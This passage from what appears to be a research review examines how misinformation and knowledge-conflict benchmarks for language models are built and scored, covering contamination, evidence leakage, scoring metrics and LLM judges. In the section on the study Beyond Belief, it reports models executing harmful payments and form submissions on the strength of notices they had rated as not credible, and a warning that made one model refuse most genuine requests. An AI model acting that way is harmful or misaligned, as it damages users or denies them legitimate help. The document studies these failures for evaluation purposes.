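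A miscount of monks would never meet those criteria, because it harms nobody and no fact-checker will write an article about it. Somebody may also correct the page before a collector sees the error. Even when a collector finds such an error, it is hard to prove that the writer made it honestly, because a Wikipedia tag records that two passages disagree but not why. Questions in which people reveal their own mistaken beliefs, like those from patients in MedRedFlag, are better evidence of honest error.

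As a result, natural benchmarks contain too many falsehoods that people have already publicly rebutted, and too few of the small mistakes that are common in ordinary documents. Researchers can find more of these small mistakes by searching for them with the help of language models. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces *WikiCollide*, a dataset of inconsistencies found this way in the English Wikipedia. However, such a search favors the errors that language models are good at noticing.

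### Debunkings learned in training

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test items or material about them. For a viral claim, that material is often the published debunking. A model trained on the debunking can reject the claim from memory, without weighing any evidence. This protects users who bring the same claim to the model, but it makes the test score misleading as a forecast of how the model will handle new claims.

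In *TripleFact*, Xu and Yan (2025) deliberately contaminated GPT-4o mini by training it further on material from their own fake-news test. When this material included the test claims with their labels, the model's score on claims collected live from the web rose from 0.62 to 0.85. When it included only articles on similar themes, without the test items, the score stayed between 0.57 and 0.63. The 23-point increase was on their own test, after training on the answers, although their abstract describes it as inflation of up to 23 percent in conventional evaluations. The experiment shows how much contamination can raise a score, but it doesn't measure how much contamination has affected existing scores.

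Lu and Setiawan looked for existing contamination. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC without evidence, first in full and then with the names hidden. The model rated the true claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true when the names were visible and certainly false when they were hidden. Hiding the names reduced the share of true claims that the model classified as true from 42.1 to 13.1 percent.

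They attribute most of this fall to memorised outcomes, because hiding the names reduced the model's confidence about three times as much for true claims as for false ones. But the model had called only 15.4 percent of the false claims true to begin with, so its confidence in them had less room to fall. In relative terms, "true" verdicts fell by 69 percent for true claims and 59 percent for false ones, a much smaller difference. They also ran GPT-2 XL, whose training text predates nearly all the claims, and it moved in the opposite direction. However, it is a poor comparison because it would have been more accurate if it had called every claim false. Memory probably explains some of the fall, but a claim about an unnamed person running for an unnamed office is also harder to judge.

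The same experiment shows another way a model can appear to resist falsehoods. With the names hidden, Qwen had less information but rejected 93.7 percent of the false claims, up from 84.6 percent, because it was mostly answering "false" by default. Its overall accuracy barely changed, because 68 percent of the claims were false. If the collection had contained no true claims, this habit would have looked like an improvement.

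The usual remedy for contamination is to use claims that appeared after the model's training ended. However, *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports that some claims in fact-checking articles published after a model's cut-off date still show strong signs of contamination. Some of these claims concern older events or policies, and others are new in wording but follow from several older facts. A collector therefore has to check the dates of the facts that settle a claim, as well as the date of the fact-checking article.

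Xu and Yan gathered posts from X every six hours for a week, then waited several days for fact-checkers to reach a verdict. They used GPT-4o mini to turn the posts into claims, which lost some of the natural wording. They also replaced real names in older claims with invented ones, so that "Pfizer suppressed reports of vaccine side effects" became a claim about "VaxGen". This prevents the model from simply recalling the verdict, but a verdict about Pfizer doesn't apply to an invented company. Unless the accompanying evidence shows whether the new claim is true, the model can only judge how likely it sounds.

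### Fact-checks among the evidence

Another problem is leakage, where the evidence given to the model already contains the verdict. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes this in a dataset of 3,000 claims from PolitiFact, where the evidence may include the fact-checker's analysis or even the label. A model can then do well by repeating what it reads, without judging whether the claim is false.

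Glockner and colleagues measured leakage in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims from fact-checking sites with Google results. They searched the evidence for web addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases that reveal a verdict, and found leaked evidence for 69.7 percent of 16,244 misinformation claims. They then checked a sample of 100 of the remaining claims by hand and found leakage in 32. The true share is probably about 77 percent, allowing for these missed cases and for false alarms in the search.

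They then trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search results alone, without the claim. It was right for 59.2 percent of claims with detected leakage and for 23.0 percent of the others. The two groups contain different mixes of verdicts, but leaked evidence still made a difference when the researchers compared it with unleaked evidence for the same claims.

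Removing the original fact-check is not enough because other organisations may check the same claim or repeat the verdict, as *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) guards against this in QuanTemp++, its set of numerical claims, by excluding more than 150 fact-checking domains and restricting the search to pages from before the claim.

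However, date restrictions are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them with nearly 400 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For 71 percent of the questions, Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cut-off, and for 41 percent, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81 and 55 percent. Some websites had updated old pages or displayed the wrong date. In one case, a 2016 article contained no later information, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. A page can also hint at the answer by what it omits. For example, if a timeline of a conflict covers events up to 2025 and mentions no war, that suggests none had broken out.

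These percentages probably overstate the risk for a typical misinformation benchmark, because El Lahib and colleagues retrieved about 100 pages per question, while a benchmark may keep only five or ten per claim. Their recommendation to strengthen the safeguards or use a stored copy of the web from the right date still applies.

The effect on scores depends on the dataset. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B either all the cleaned evidence in AVeriTeC or only the pages they could date to before the claim. Accuracy was 84.4 percent with all the evidence and 78.2 percent with only the earlier pages. Part of this 6.3-point gap (calculated before rounding) comes from missing evidence, since they found no datable earlier page for 54 percent of the claims. For the remaining claims, the gap was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight.

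Lu and Setiawan found almost no gap on QuanTemp++, and only 4.1 percent of its evidence appeared to postdate the claim. This suggests that the builders' safeguards worked, but Lu and Setiawan took most of the dates from web addresses and search snippets, so they could have missed the updated pages and changing sidebars that El Lahib and colleagues describe.

Strict cleaning also creates a difficulty, because there is often nothing that refutes a false claim until someone fact-checks it. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. No reliable source had said that it would not, and fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it assumed the vaccines contained a substance harvested from sharks. Of the 100 claims that Glockner's team sampled and read by hand, only 15 had refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check.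 For many of the others, the best answer to "Is this true?" is that the evidence does not settle it, and the scoring has to allow for that.

### Choices for a collector

The source should match the intended use. Chatbot conversations are best for testing how a model handles its users' mistaken beliefs, and search results are best for testing a system that reads the web. Fact-checkers' archives already include verdicts, which saves a great deal of work, but they over-represent viral claims. Honest errors take more work to collect, around half an hour per item if WikiContradict is a guide.

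Researchers who keep a falsehood's original wording preserve the tone of a rumour or a worried question, but they also keep any private details in it. Rewriting the text protects the people who wrote it and lets researchers present one claim in several ways. Guo and colleagues did both, and a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten text should report separate scores for each.

Old claims have settled verdicts and are the right choice for measuring how a model handles myths that are still in circulation. New claims are better for predicting how it will handle new myths, although some of their labels will turn out to be wrong. A collection can include both, as long as each item lists the dates of the claim, the verdict and the facts behind the verdict.

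Whether to remove fact-checks also depends on whether the claim is an old myth or a new rumour. In real use, a search system asked about an old myth will usually find the debunking, so removing it makes the test unrealistically hard. For a new rumour, leaving the fact-checks in makes the test too easy. Once the pages are stored, it takes little extra work to run each claim with and without the fact-checks, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the system depends on them.

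Collectors also have to decide which documents to keep. Keeping whatever a search returns, as DRUID does, better represents the documents a model will be given in use, but selecting documents that have already misled a model, as RAGuard does, produces a larger number of difficult cases per hour of work.

Annotation money is best spent on having a second person judge every item. Liu and colleagues paid 35 cents per question for most of QACC, so a second worker for all 1,510 questions would have added about 530 dollars in wages. When the two workers disagree, an expert can decide, or the collector can keep the item and record both answers.

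## Scoring how a model responds to a falsehood

There are several ways to score a model's response to a false passage, and they can make the same model look resistant or gullible.

### Before and after

The tester first asks the question without the passage, to identify errors the model would make anyway, then asks it again with the passage and classifies the change in its answer. The second run should be a new conversation, because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it.

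The model's first answer should be one it gives reliably. Models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests, so Sun and colleagues count an answer as a belief only if the model gives it under every wording of the question and also rejects the contradictory alternative. This rule selects the beliefs in which the model is most confident. Those are probably the hardest to change, so the test may understate how often false text misleads the model about other things.

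Kortukov and colleagues keep only the questions that a model first answered wrongly, show it a true passage for each, and sort its second answers into three groups. In their example about Tesla's illness, a model that first answered "malaria" can repeat it (memory kept), switch to the passage's "cholera" (a correct update), or switch to another wrong answer such as "typhoid" (an incorrect update).

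To adapt this to false passages, the tester starts with questions the model answered correctly, which reverses the value of the first two outcomes.

| Second answer | True passage, first answer wrong | False passage, first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | Memory kept (failure) | Memory kept (success) |
| The passage's answer | Correct update (success) | Falsehood accepted (failure) |
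| Another wrong answer | Incorrect update (failure) | Other error (failure) |

The original definition of an incorrect update would group accepted falsehoods with unrelated errors. A misinformation test needs to separate them because the acceptance rate should count only accepted falsehoods. This rate is the share of falsehoods that a model repeats, endorses or acts on. Suppose a model keeps its answer on 60 of 100 questions, accepts the falsehood on 25 and makes some other error on 15. Its acceptance rate is 25 percent, its accuracy has fallen by 40 points, and its memorization ratio, which ignores other errors, is 60/85, or 0.71. Publishing the three counts lets readers calculate any of these figures. Responses that report both answers or point out the conflict need a separate category, since they are neither acceptance nor plain repetition.

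Deciding whether two answers are the same can be difficult. In *CUB*, a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen 7B where the band the White Stripes originated, and it answered "Detroit". When they gave it a passage that said "Bristol" and applied a method meant to resolve such conflicts, it answered "Michigan". They describe this answer as matching neither the passage nor the model's memory, but Detroit is in Michigan, so the model had not accepted anything false. Kortukov and colleagues avoid some of these errors by using BEM, a model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A person may still need to check broader answers like "Michigan".

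Any added text can change an answer, so a third run with an irrelevant passage provides a useful baseline. These passages need to be checked to confirm that they are irrelevant. For 244 of the supposedly irrelevant passages in CUB's Natural Questions data, 14 percent of the total, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after seeing the passage. Some of these passages were only a page heading, such as "Scythe" for a question about the grim reaper's weapon.

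### The ACU score

Sorting answers into categories misses changes in confidence that don't alter the answer. Hagström and colleagues capture these with a score called accumulated context usage (ACU), which they introduced along with DRUID. The model judges a claim as True, False or None (meaning it can't tell), first without evidence and then with it. Write $P(t \mid C)$ for the probability it gives to verdict $t$ on claim $C$ alone, and $P(t \mid C,E)$ for the probability once it also has evidence $E$. The rescaled change is

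$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{1 - P(t \mid C)} & \text{if } P(t \mid C,E) \geq P(t \mid C), \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{P(t \mid C)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An increase is thus a fraction of the largest possible increase, and a decrease is a fraction of the largest possible decrease. The score averages the three changes:

$$\mathrm{ACU} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{t} D(t,S)\, \Delta P(t).$$

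Here $S$ is the evidence's stance, and $D(t,S)$ is 1 for the verdict the evidence favours and −1 for the other two. ACU ranges from −1 to 1. Hagström and colleagues call a negative score "context-repulsion", because the model has moved away from what the evidence supports.

Take a passage that refutes a claim and changes the model's probabilities as follows.

| Verdict | Before | After | $\Delta P$ | $D$ | Product |
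|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4/0.6 = −0.67 | −1 | 0.67 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| False | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |

The products add up to 1.24, and dividing by three gives an ACU of about 0.41.

Hagström and colleagues wanted to fix two problems with earlier measures. Some measured any change in a model's output, whether or not it was related to the passage. Others compared logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, which are hard to compare between models because they have no common scale. However, the rescaling in ACU can turn a small change in probability into a high score. If a refuting passage moves the probabilities of True, None and False from 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, the ACU is 0.6. That is higher than in the worked case, although the model already strongly favored False. Scores for passages that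 agree with a model's first verdict should therefore be averaged separately from scores for passages that contradict it.

ACU depends on which verdict a passage favours, not on whether the passage is true. If the claim in the worked case is false and the passage correctly refutes it, a score of 0.41 means the model has partly corrected an error. If the claim is true and the passage is false, the same score means the passage has misled the model. A high ACU is good for true evidence and bad for false evidence, so a test that includes both needs a separate average for each. Suppose half the passages are true. A model that scores 0.8 on true passages and 0 on false ones has the same overall average as a model that scores 0.4 on both, but only the first distinguishes true passages from false ones.

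The calculation also requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. CUB has a related score that uses $\Delta P$ only for the answer the passage supports. Hagström and colleagues could not calculate this score for the models they accessed through a company's interface, including GPT-4.1. A tester can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this costs more and is imprecise for rare verdicts.

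### Accuracy, ratings, repetition and action

Accuracy drop, the difference between a model's accuracy without false passages and with them, is the easiest measure to calculate, but it hides changes that cancel out. A fall from 80 correct answers to 70 could mean that ten correct answers became wrong, or that 25 became wrong and 15 wrong answers became correct. Accuracy drop also doesn't show whether the new errors came from the false passages.

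Belief ratings can reveal smaller changes, but a low rating doesn't guarantee that a model will behave cautiously. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had five models rate the credibility of 196 false notices from 1 to 7. Each model then received a user's request based on the notice, along with simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and submitting forms. Even after rating a notice 3 or lower, the models carried out the harmful action in 27 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. Asking for a rating also changes what a model does next, so a test of actions should include a version without the rating.

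Another approach is to check whether the model repeats the false claim. A word search counts rebuttals as acceptance, because a rebuttal usually restates the claim. It can also miss the misleading part of a response. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Some models no longer gave the posts' inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson. The misleading wording had this effect even when the training text put the number at 24. A search for only the inflated number would have missed the claim that people had been arrested for arson.

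A model that repeats a falsehood doesn't always act on it. Tian and Rizoiu also trained eight models on false documents and tested them with a card game called Guess the Capital. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, they made the false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. The direct answers therefore exaggerated the effect on the models' decisions. Kanaan's experiment had the opposite problem, since low ratings made the models look safer than they were.

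Recording actions comes closest to measuring harm, but an action can reflect obedience to the user as well as belief in the notice. Harmful actions fell to 54 percent of their previous level when users forwarded the details and left the decision to the model instead of asking for a specific action. Kanaan and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that acts silently from one that acts and warns the user.

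Automatic scoring of actions needs testing on items where the right response is known. After running two models, Kanaan and colleagues discovered that 58 of their genuine payment requests called for the wrong tool, so the scorer had marked every correct response to them as a failure. They rebuilt the items and reran all five models.

### Discrimination and general distrust

A test needs true control items because a model can reject falsehoods without recognising them, as Qwen3-14B did when it answered "false" by default. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026), a benchmark of financial claims in several languages, reports that every model it tested did significantly worse on true statements and tended to call them false. The controls should resemble the false items in topic, length and format, or a model could tell them apart by style. Kanaan and colleagues paired each false notice with a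 genuine one from the same fictional organisation.

The usual measure for ratings is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of true items accepted against the share of false items accepted as the rating required for acceptance falls. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true item has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

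Suppose a model rates three true items 6, 5 and 4, and three false items 5, 3 and 2. The true item is rated higher in seven of the nine true-false pairs and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. If a warning lowers every rating by one point, the false items look less credible but the AUC is still 0.83. The model has become more distrustful but no better at telling true from false. If the warning instead lowers only the false items, to 3, 2 and 1, the AUC rises to 1.

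Psychologists have met the same problem in training people to resist misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied ROC analysis to data from existing studies of educational games and reached the conclusion in their title, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* tested one of these games with Indian headlines. In the part of the experiment that matched an earlier study, players did not become significantly better at telling true headlines from fake ones, but they became more distrustful of headlines in general.

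For yes-or-no decisions, signal detection theory separates the two effects. Let $H$ be the share of true items that a model accepts and $F$ the share of false items that it accepts. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher criterion $c$ means more distrust. Kanaan and colleagues gave Gemini-3.6-Flash a short warning that urgent messages about deadlines or fees are often fraudulent. Harmful actions fell from 29 to 7 percent, but correct actions on genuine notices also fell, from 89 to 48 percent. From these figures, $d'$ was about 1.8 before the warning and 1.4 after it, while $c$ rose from −0.3 to 0.8. The warning made the model much more reluctant to act, with no sign that it got better at choosing when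 to act. That may be a good trade for bank transfers but a poor one for calendar entries. For some notices, such as a false change of venue, the model had no information that could reveal the falsehood, so only caution could have offered protection.

Kanaan and colleagues also measured AUC and the criterion $c$ in a separate experiment, in which models rated generated stories and genuine information. Adding an unrelated message made Llama-3.1-8B more distrustful, raising $c$ by 0.28, but left its AUC almost unchanged (0.672 before and 0.671 after). Instructions to be sceptical raised the AUC of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 0.726 to 0.821 and also made it much more distrustful. These AUC values don't measure how well the models detect falsehoods. Annotators checked 150 of the generated stories and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false, so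 a model was right to rate most of them as credible.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) provides a clearer test, with 240 false claims written by GPT-4o and 40 true claims about the same events. A full briefing on misinformation raised one model's average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered its rating of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. A different briefing made Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements worse, lowering its rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 without lowering its rating of false claims. Without the 40 true claims, this second briefing would have looked useless rather than harmful.

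A criterion measured under one prompt may not hold under another. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that attempts to change models' bias mainly shifted the criterion and left discrimination roughly the same, and concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together. Testers comparing acceptance rates between models should use each model's deployment prompt or also report a measure such as AUC.

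### The choice of judge

Longer responses need a person or another language model to score them. A model used this way is called a judge, and it can have trouble scoring text that contradicts what it learned in training.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made counterfactual versions by swapping names, dates and places. Nine open-weight models then turned each set of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. The models were supposed to follow the data even when it was false, so when the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, that counted as an error.

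Two judges rated the same outputs for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored counterfactual items 0.049 points below factual ones. The difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores was 0.177 points, between three and four times as much. The researchers could have concluded from DeepSeek's scores alone that models resist data they disbelieve, but Kimi's scores showed hardly any effect.

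Kimi agreed with the human annotators more closely than DeepSeek did. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.71 both on the 540 outputs used to refine the judging instructions and on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's fell from 0.56 to 0.35 on the new outputs, although the researchers had refined the instructions using DeepSeek. On the original sample, DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human label 81 percent of the time, which seems adequate but did not reveal its bias against counterfactual items.

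Even the small difference in Kimi's scores may come from Kimi's errors as a judge. Kimi scored factual items 0.35 points higher than the human annotators did, but counterfactual items only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point gap is nearly four times the effect found using Kimi's scores. The gap can't simply be subtracted from that effect, because the labelled sample deliberately overrepresented low-scoring outputs and because, with about 216 outputs per condition, the gap is uncertain by roughly 0.2 points. The experiment is good evidence that any effect is small, but it can't show that there is one.

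Judges can also fail when the reference answer is false. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges whether a response matched the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, mainly because judges rejected responses that matched. More plausible replacements caused smaller drops. When the replacement was the judge's own mistaken answer, the problem almost disappeared, which suggests that the judges were relying on their memory. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, but GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points in any of the main tests, so a newer judge may avoid most of it.

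The simplest solution is a response format that doesn't need a judge, such as multiple choice or a fixed set of verdicts. Sun and colleagues switched to multiple choice after GPT-4o, acting as the judge, did not credit an answer that correctly followed a false passage recommending motor oil for toothache. If a judge is necessary, people should label a sample of responses to both true and false items, and the tester should compare the judge's errors on each, because a single overall agreement figure can hide a difference between them.

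Judging the same responses twice shows how much scores vary by chance. In the tests by Kochelka and colleagues, an identical second run changed 8.9 percent of Kimi's scores and 11.1 percent of DeepSeek's. Researchers also shouldn't tell the judge which items are false unless the scoring rule requires it. Telling DeepSeek whether the data was factual, fictional or counterfactual changed 23.5 percent of its scores and lowered its agreement with the human labels from 0.59 to 0.50.

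## Comparing results on knowledge-conflict tests

Knowledge-conflict tests built from real documents have given different results from synthetic ones. Models that seem to ignore a contradicting passage in one test readily follow one in another, and techniques that work almost perfectly on artificial sentences do little on longer passages. Who wrote the text may partly explain these differences, but the tests also differ in their questions, models, prompts and scoring.

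### How often evidence and memory disagree

DRUID contains 5,490 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence. Most of its 1,329 claims come from fact-checking sites in several countries, and 224 concern disputed territories, such as whether Sapodilla Cay belongs to Guatemala. For each claim, Hagström and colleagues combined the fact-checker's summary with up to four passages from web searches. Annotators judged that 1,760 pieces of evidence refuted the claim, 909 supported it, 2,730 did not settle it and 91 were irrelevant. For 451 claims, some of the evidence supported the claim and some refuted it.

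The researchers compared DRUID with CounterFact and ConflictQA, rewriting the latter two as claims with evidence. Every claim in their version of CounterFact is false, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". Each claim appears once with a sentence that repeats it and once with a sentence that corrects it, in this case by naming Google as Hinton's employer. Each claim in ConflictQA is an answer that Llama 2 7B gave from memory, paired with one passage for it and one against. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, an older open model popular in research.

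A memory conflict occurs when the model's verdict without evidence is the opposite of the one the evidence favours. For Llama, this happened with 97.41 percent of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71.16 percent of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58.09 percent of the supporting evidence in DRUID. Hagström and colleagues conclude that conflicts are less common in realistic settings.

Each of these three figures is the higher of two rates for its dataset. The rates for the other side were 2.59 percent in CounterFact, 28.83 percent in ConflictQA and 7.10 percent in DRUID. The two synthetic sets pair every claim with one passage on each side, so about half of their passages will conflict with any model that gives a definite verdict, whichever side it takes. In DRUID, 653 of the 2,669 passages that took a side conflicted with Llama's verdict, which is 24 percent of those passages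 and 12 percent of all the evidence. The conclusion therefore holds, and the gap is wider than the three headline figures show.

The DRUID figure is still a poor estimate of how often conflicts occur in a deployed system. The designers balanced true, false and half-true claims as far as they could, whereas the claims ordinary users ask about aren't balanced this way. Llama also called most claims false before it was given any evidence, including 58 percent of those with supporting evidence. Some of these conflicts may therefore reflect a general tendency to reject the kind of claim that fact-checkers examine, rather than memorized facts about the claim.

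Pythia classified 60 percent of the false claims in its version of CounterFact as true before it was given any evidence, even though the dataset uses facts chosen to conflict with its memory. Apparently, a model can complete "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by" correctly and still accept a false version of the sentence. Hagström and colleagues checked the change of format by switching off the same attention heads, components that carry information between words, in both versions of the dataset. The effects were similar, but that doesn't establish that Pythia recognised the claims as false.

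### Moving away from the evidence

A negative ACU score means a model moved away from the evidence. The published averages are sums of the changes for the three verdicts, so the values below are divided by three to fit the scale from −1 to 1.

| Dataset and evidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, supporting | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| CounterFact, refuting | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| ConflictQA, supporting | 0.55 | 0.58 |
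| ConflictQA, refuting | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| DRUID, supporting | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| DRUID, refuting | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Three of the eight averages for the synthetic sets are negative, but none of the four for DRUID are. Hagström and colleagues therefore report that models moved away from the evidence in synthetic sets but rarely from real evidence.

This contrast is less sharp in the verdicts than in the scores. After reading the refuting passages in ConflictQA, Llama labelled 35 percent of the claims true, down from 71 percent, which was a change in the right direction. Its score was still negative because it usually switched to "None", meaning that the evidence was insufficient, and ACU counts a shift towards "None" as a mistake when a passage refutes the claim.

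Some of those passages don't contradict the claims they are meant to refute. For example, one claim is that the Canadian women's field hockey team plays field hockey, and its passage says that the team also plays football. Given that passage, a model is still correct to call the claim true.

Pythia called 97 percent of the ConflictQA claims true after a refuting passage and 99 percent after a supporting one, so it barely distinguished between them. On DRUID claims with real refuting evidence, its share of "True" verdicts rose from 25 to 31 percent after it read the evidence, although its average ACU stayed just above zero.

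Insufficient evidence had a larger effect. On about 2,000 DRUID passages that did not settle the claim, Pythia's share of "True" verdicts rose from 53 to 77 percent. It almost never answered "None", while Llama did so in 60 percent of these cases. The synthetic sets could not have revealed this weakness in Pythia, because all their passages supposedly settle the claim.

The prompt affected the comparison between datasets too. Hagström and colleagues chose their main prompts by testing about 21 candidates on 390 DRUID examples. With the chosen prompt, Llama's average ACU across all types of evidence was 0.28 on DRUID, 0.25 on CounterFact and 0.24 on ConflictQA. With a plain prompt with no worked examples, it was 0.11 on DRUID and 0.19 on each of the others. The plain prompt's results alone would suggest that synthetic tests exaggerate how well Llama uses evidence, while the chosen prompt's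 results suggest that they slightly understate it.

The prompt chosen for Llama also asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim, which a model can answer correctly without believing the evidence. After reading a sentence that repeated a false CounterFact claim word for word, Llama sided with the claim 74 percent of the time. This rate does not show that Llama was gullible, because a sentence supports an identical claim and an ideal reader would have said so every time.

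One of the paper's examples of good context use involves false text. An invented passage in ConflictQA credits the opera *The Nose* to Michael Figgis instead of Dmitri Shostakovich. Llama's probability for the true claim that Shostakovich composed it fell from 0.48 to 0.03, which gives an ACU of about 0.34.

If real evidence does affect models differently, its origin is only one possible explanation. DRUID covers politics, health and other contested subjects, while the synthetic claims mostly state single facts from Wikidata. DRUID's evidence averages 745 characters, compared with 570 in ConflictQA and 45 in CounterFact. About 37 percent of it contains hedging words, compared with 15 percent in ConflictQA and almost none in CounterFact. Rewriting the synthetic items as claims gave all three datasets the same answer format but did not remove these differences.

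Llama's high score on refuting evidence in DRUID may partly reflect how fact-checkers write. Both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site, and Hagström and colleagues suggest that fact-checking articles address the claim directly and assertively. Such sites supplied 41 percent of the dataset, but only 14 percent of a larger collection that was not limited to the top-ranked pages. ACU correlated only weakly with individual features such as length or wording, and the researchers caution that correlations can't establish why the models followed a passage.

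### Correcting wrong answers with real documents

Kortukov and colleagues tested models on six question-answering datasets by pairing each model's wrong answers with true passages. The following percentages show how often three of those models repeated the wrong answer after being given the true passage.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
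| SQuAD | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NewsQA | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Kortukov and colleagues found that their three main models (Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B) ignored conflicting documents 0.1 to 6.2 percent of the time. Longpre and colleagues, using swapped names, had reported rates of up to 20 percent on Natural Questions and 75 percent on NewsQA. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring conflicting documents is "not a significant practical problem".

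The two studies differed in their models and prompts as well as their documents. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on each dataset. Kortukov and colleagues used newer chat models without that extra training and chose the prompt that gave the most correct answers, often one telling the model to extract information directly from the context. That instruction should lower the rate of repeated answers for any kind of document.

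The studies also scored answers differently. When Kortukov and colleagues used exact matching and left out their filters, Llama 2's rate rose from 1.4 to 7.3 percent on Natural Questions and from 0.8 to 2.8 percent on NewsQA. Exact matching treats "three" and "3" as different answers, so some questions that the model had already answered correctly end up in the test. This could explain a fair part of the gap on Natural Questions but hardly any on NewsQA.

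Swapped passages have also produced rates this low, both for T5 on questions whose answers were not in its extra training and for a model that read several passages at once. Those memorization ratios measure something slightly different, but they are evidence against the idea that models keep their answers because swapped passages are unrealistic. The extra training more likely caused the highest early figures.

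The two experiments also differed in the remembered answers they tested, which were correct for Longpre and colleagues but wrong for Kortukov and colleagues. Many wrong answers are probably guesses, which should be easier to override than a fact that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. More true documents can't separate this effect from the effect of realism, because a true document contradicts a model only when the model is wrong. Testing correct memories against real text requires real documents that make false claims.

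On TriviaQA, the rate is higher for models that know more, which suggests that confidence matters. GPT-3.5 had only 766 usable questions left out of 7,785, compared with 2,555 for Llama 2 7B. The remaining wrong answers may include more firmly held beliefs, or more questions where the dataset's own answer is wrong. Kortukov and colleagues read 100 cases in which Mixtral had apparently switched to another wrong answer. In 13 the model was right and the dataset was wrong, in 10 the model's answer was also acceptable, and in 42 the problem was the answer's format. They did not publish a similar check of the repeated answers, so some of the 12 percent for GPT-3.5 may not be errors.

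### Parametric bias

In the few cases where a model repeated its wrong answer, that answer was more likely to appear in the passage the model had been given. For Llama 2 7B, it appeared there in 32 to 88 percent of these cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 28 percent of all questions. In one example, the question asks for the main performer at the Super Bowl halftime show, and the passage says that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had first answered "Beyoncé" and did not change its answer.

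Kortukov and colleagues use the term "parametric bias" for a model's greater tendency to keep a wrong answer from memory when the document happens to mention that answer. Llama 2's failure rate was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points higher when the passage contained the wrong answer than when it didn't. For GPT-3.5, the increase was 2.4 to 21.4 points.

Passages that mention a tempting alternative may be harder to read, so the researchers also edited the text. In one experiment, they replaced the first token of the wrong answer with a space. On SearchQA, this reduced the rate at which Llama 2 repeated that answer from 2.2 to 0.7 percent, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 61.5 to 60.9 percent, because the model mostly gave a different wrong answer instead. Parametric bias can therefore explain which mistake a model makes without being the only reason it makes one.

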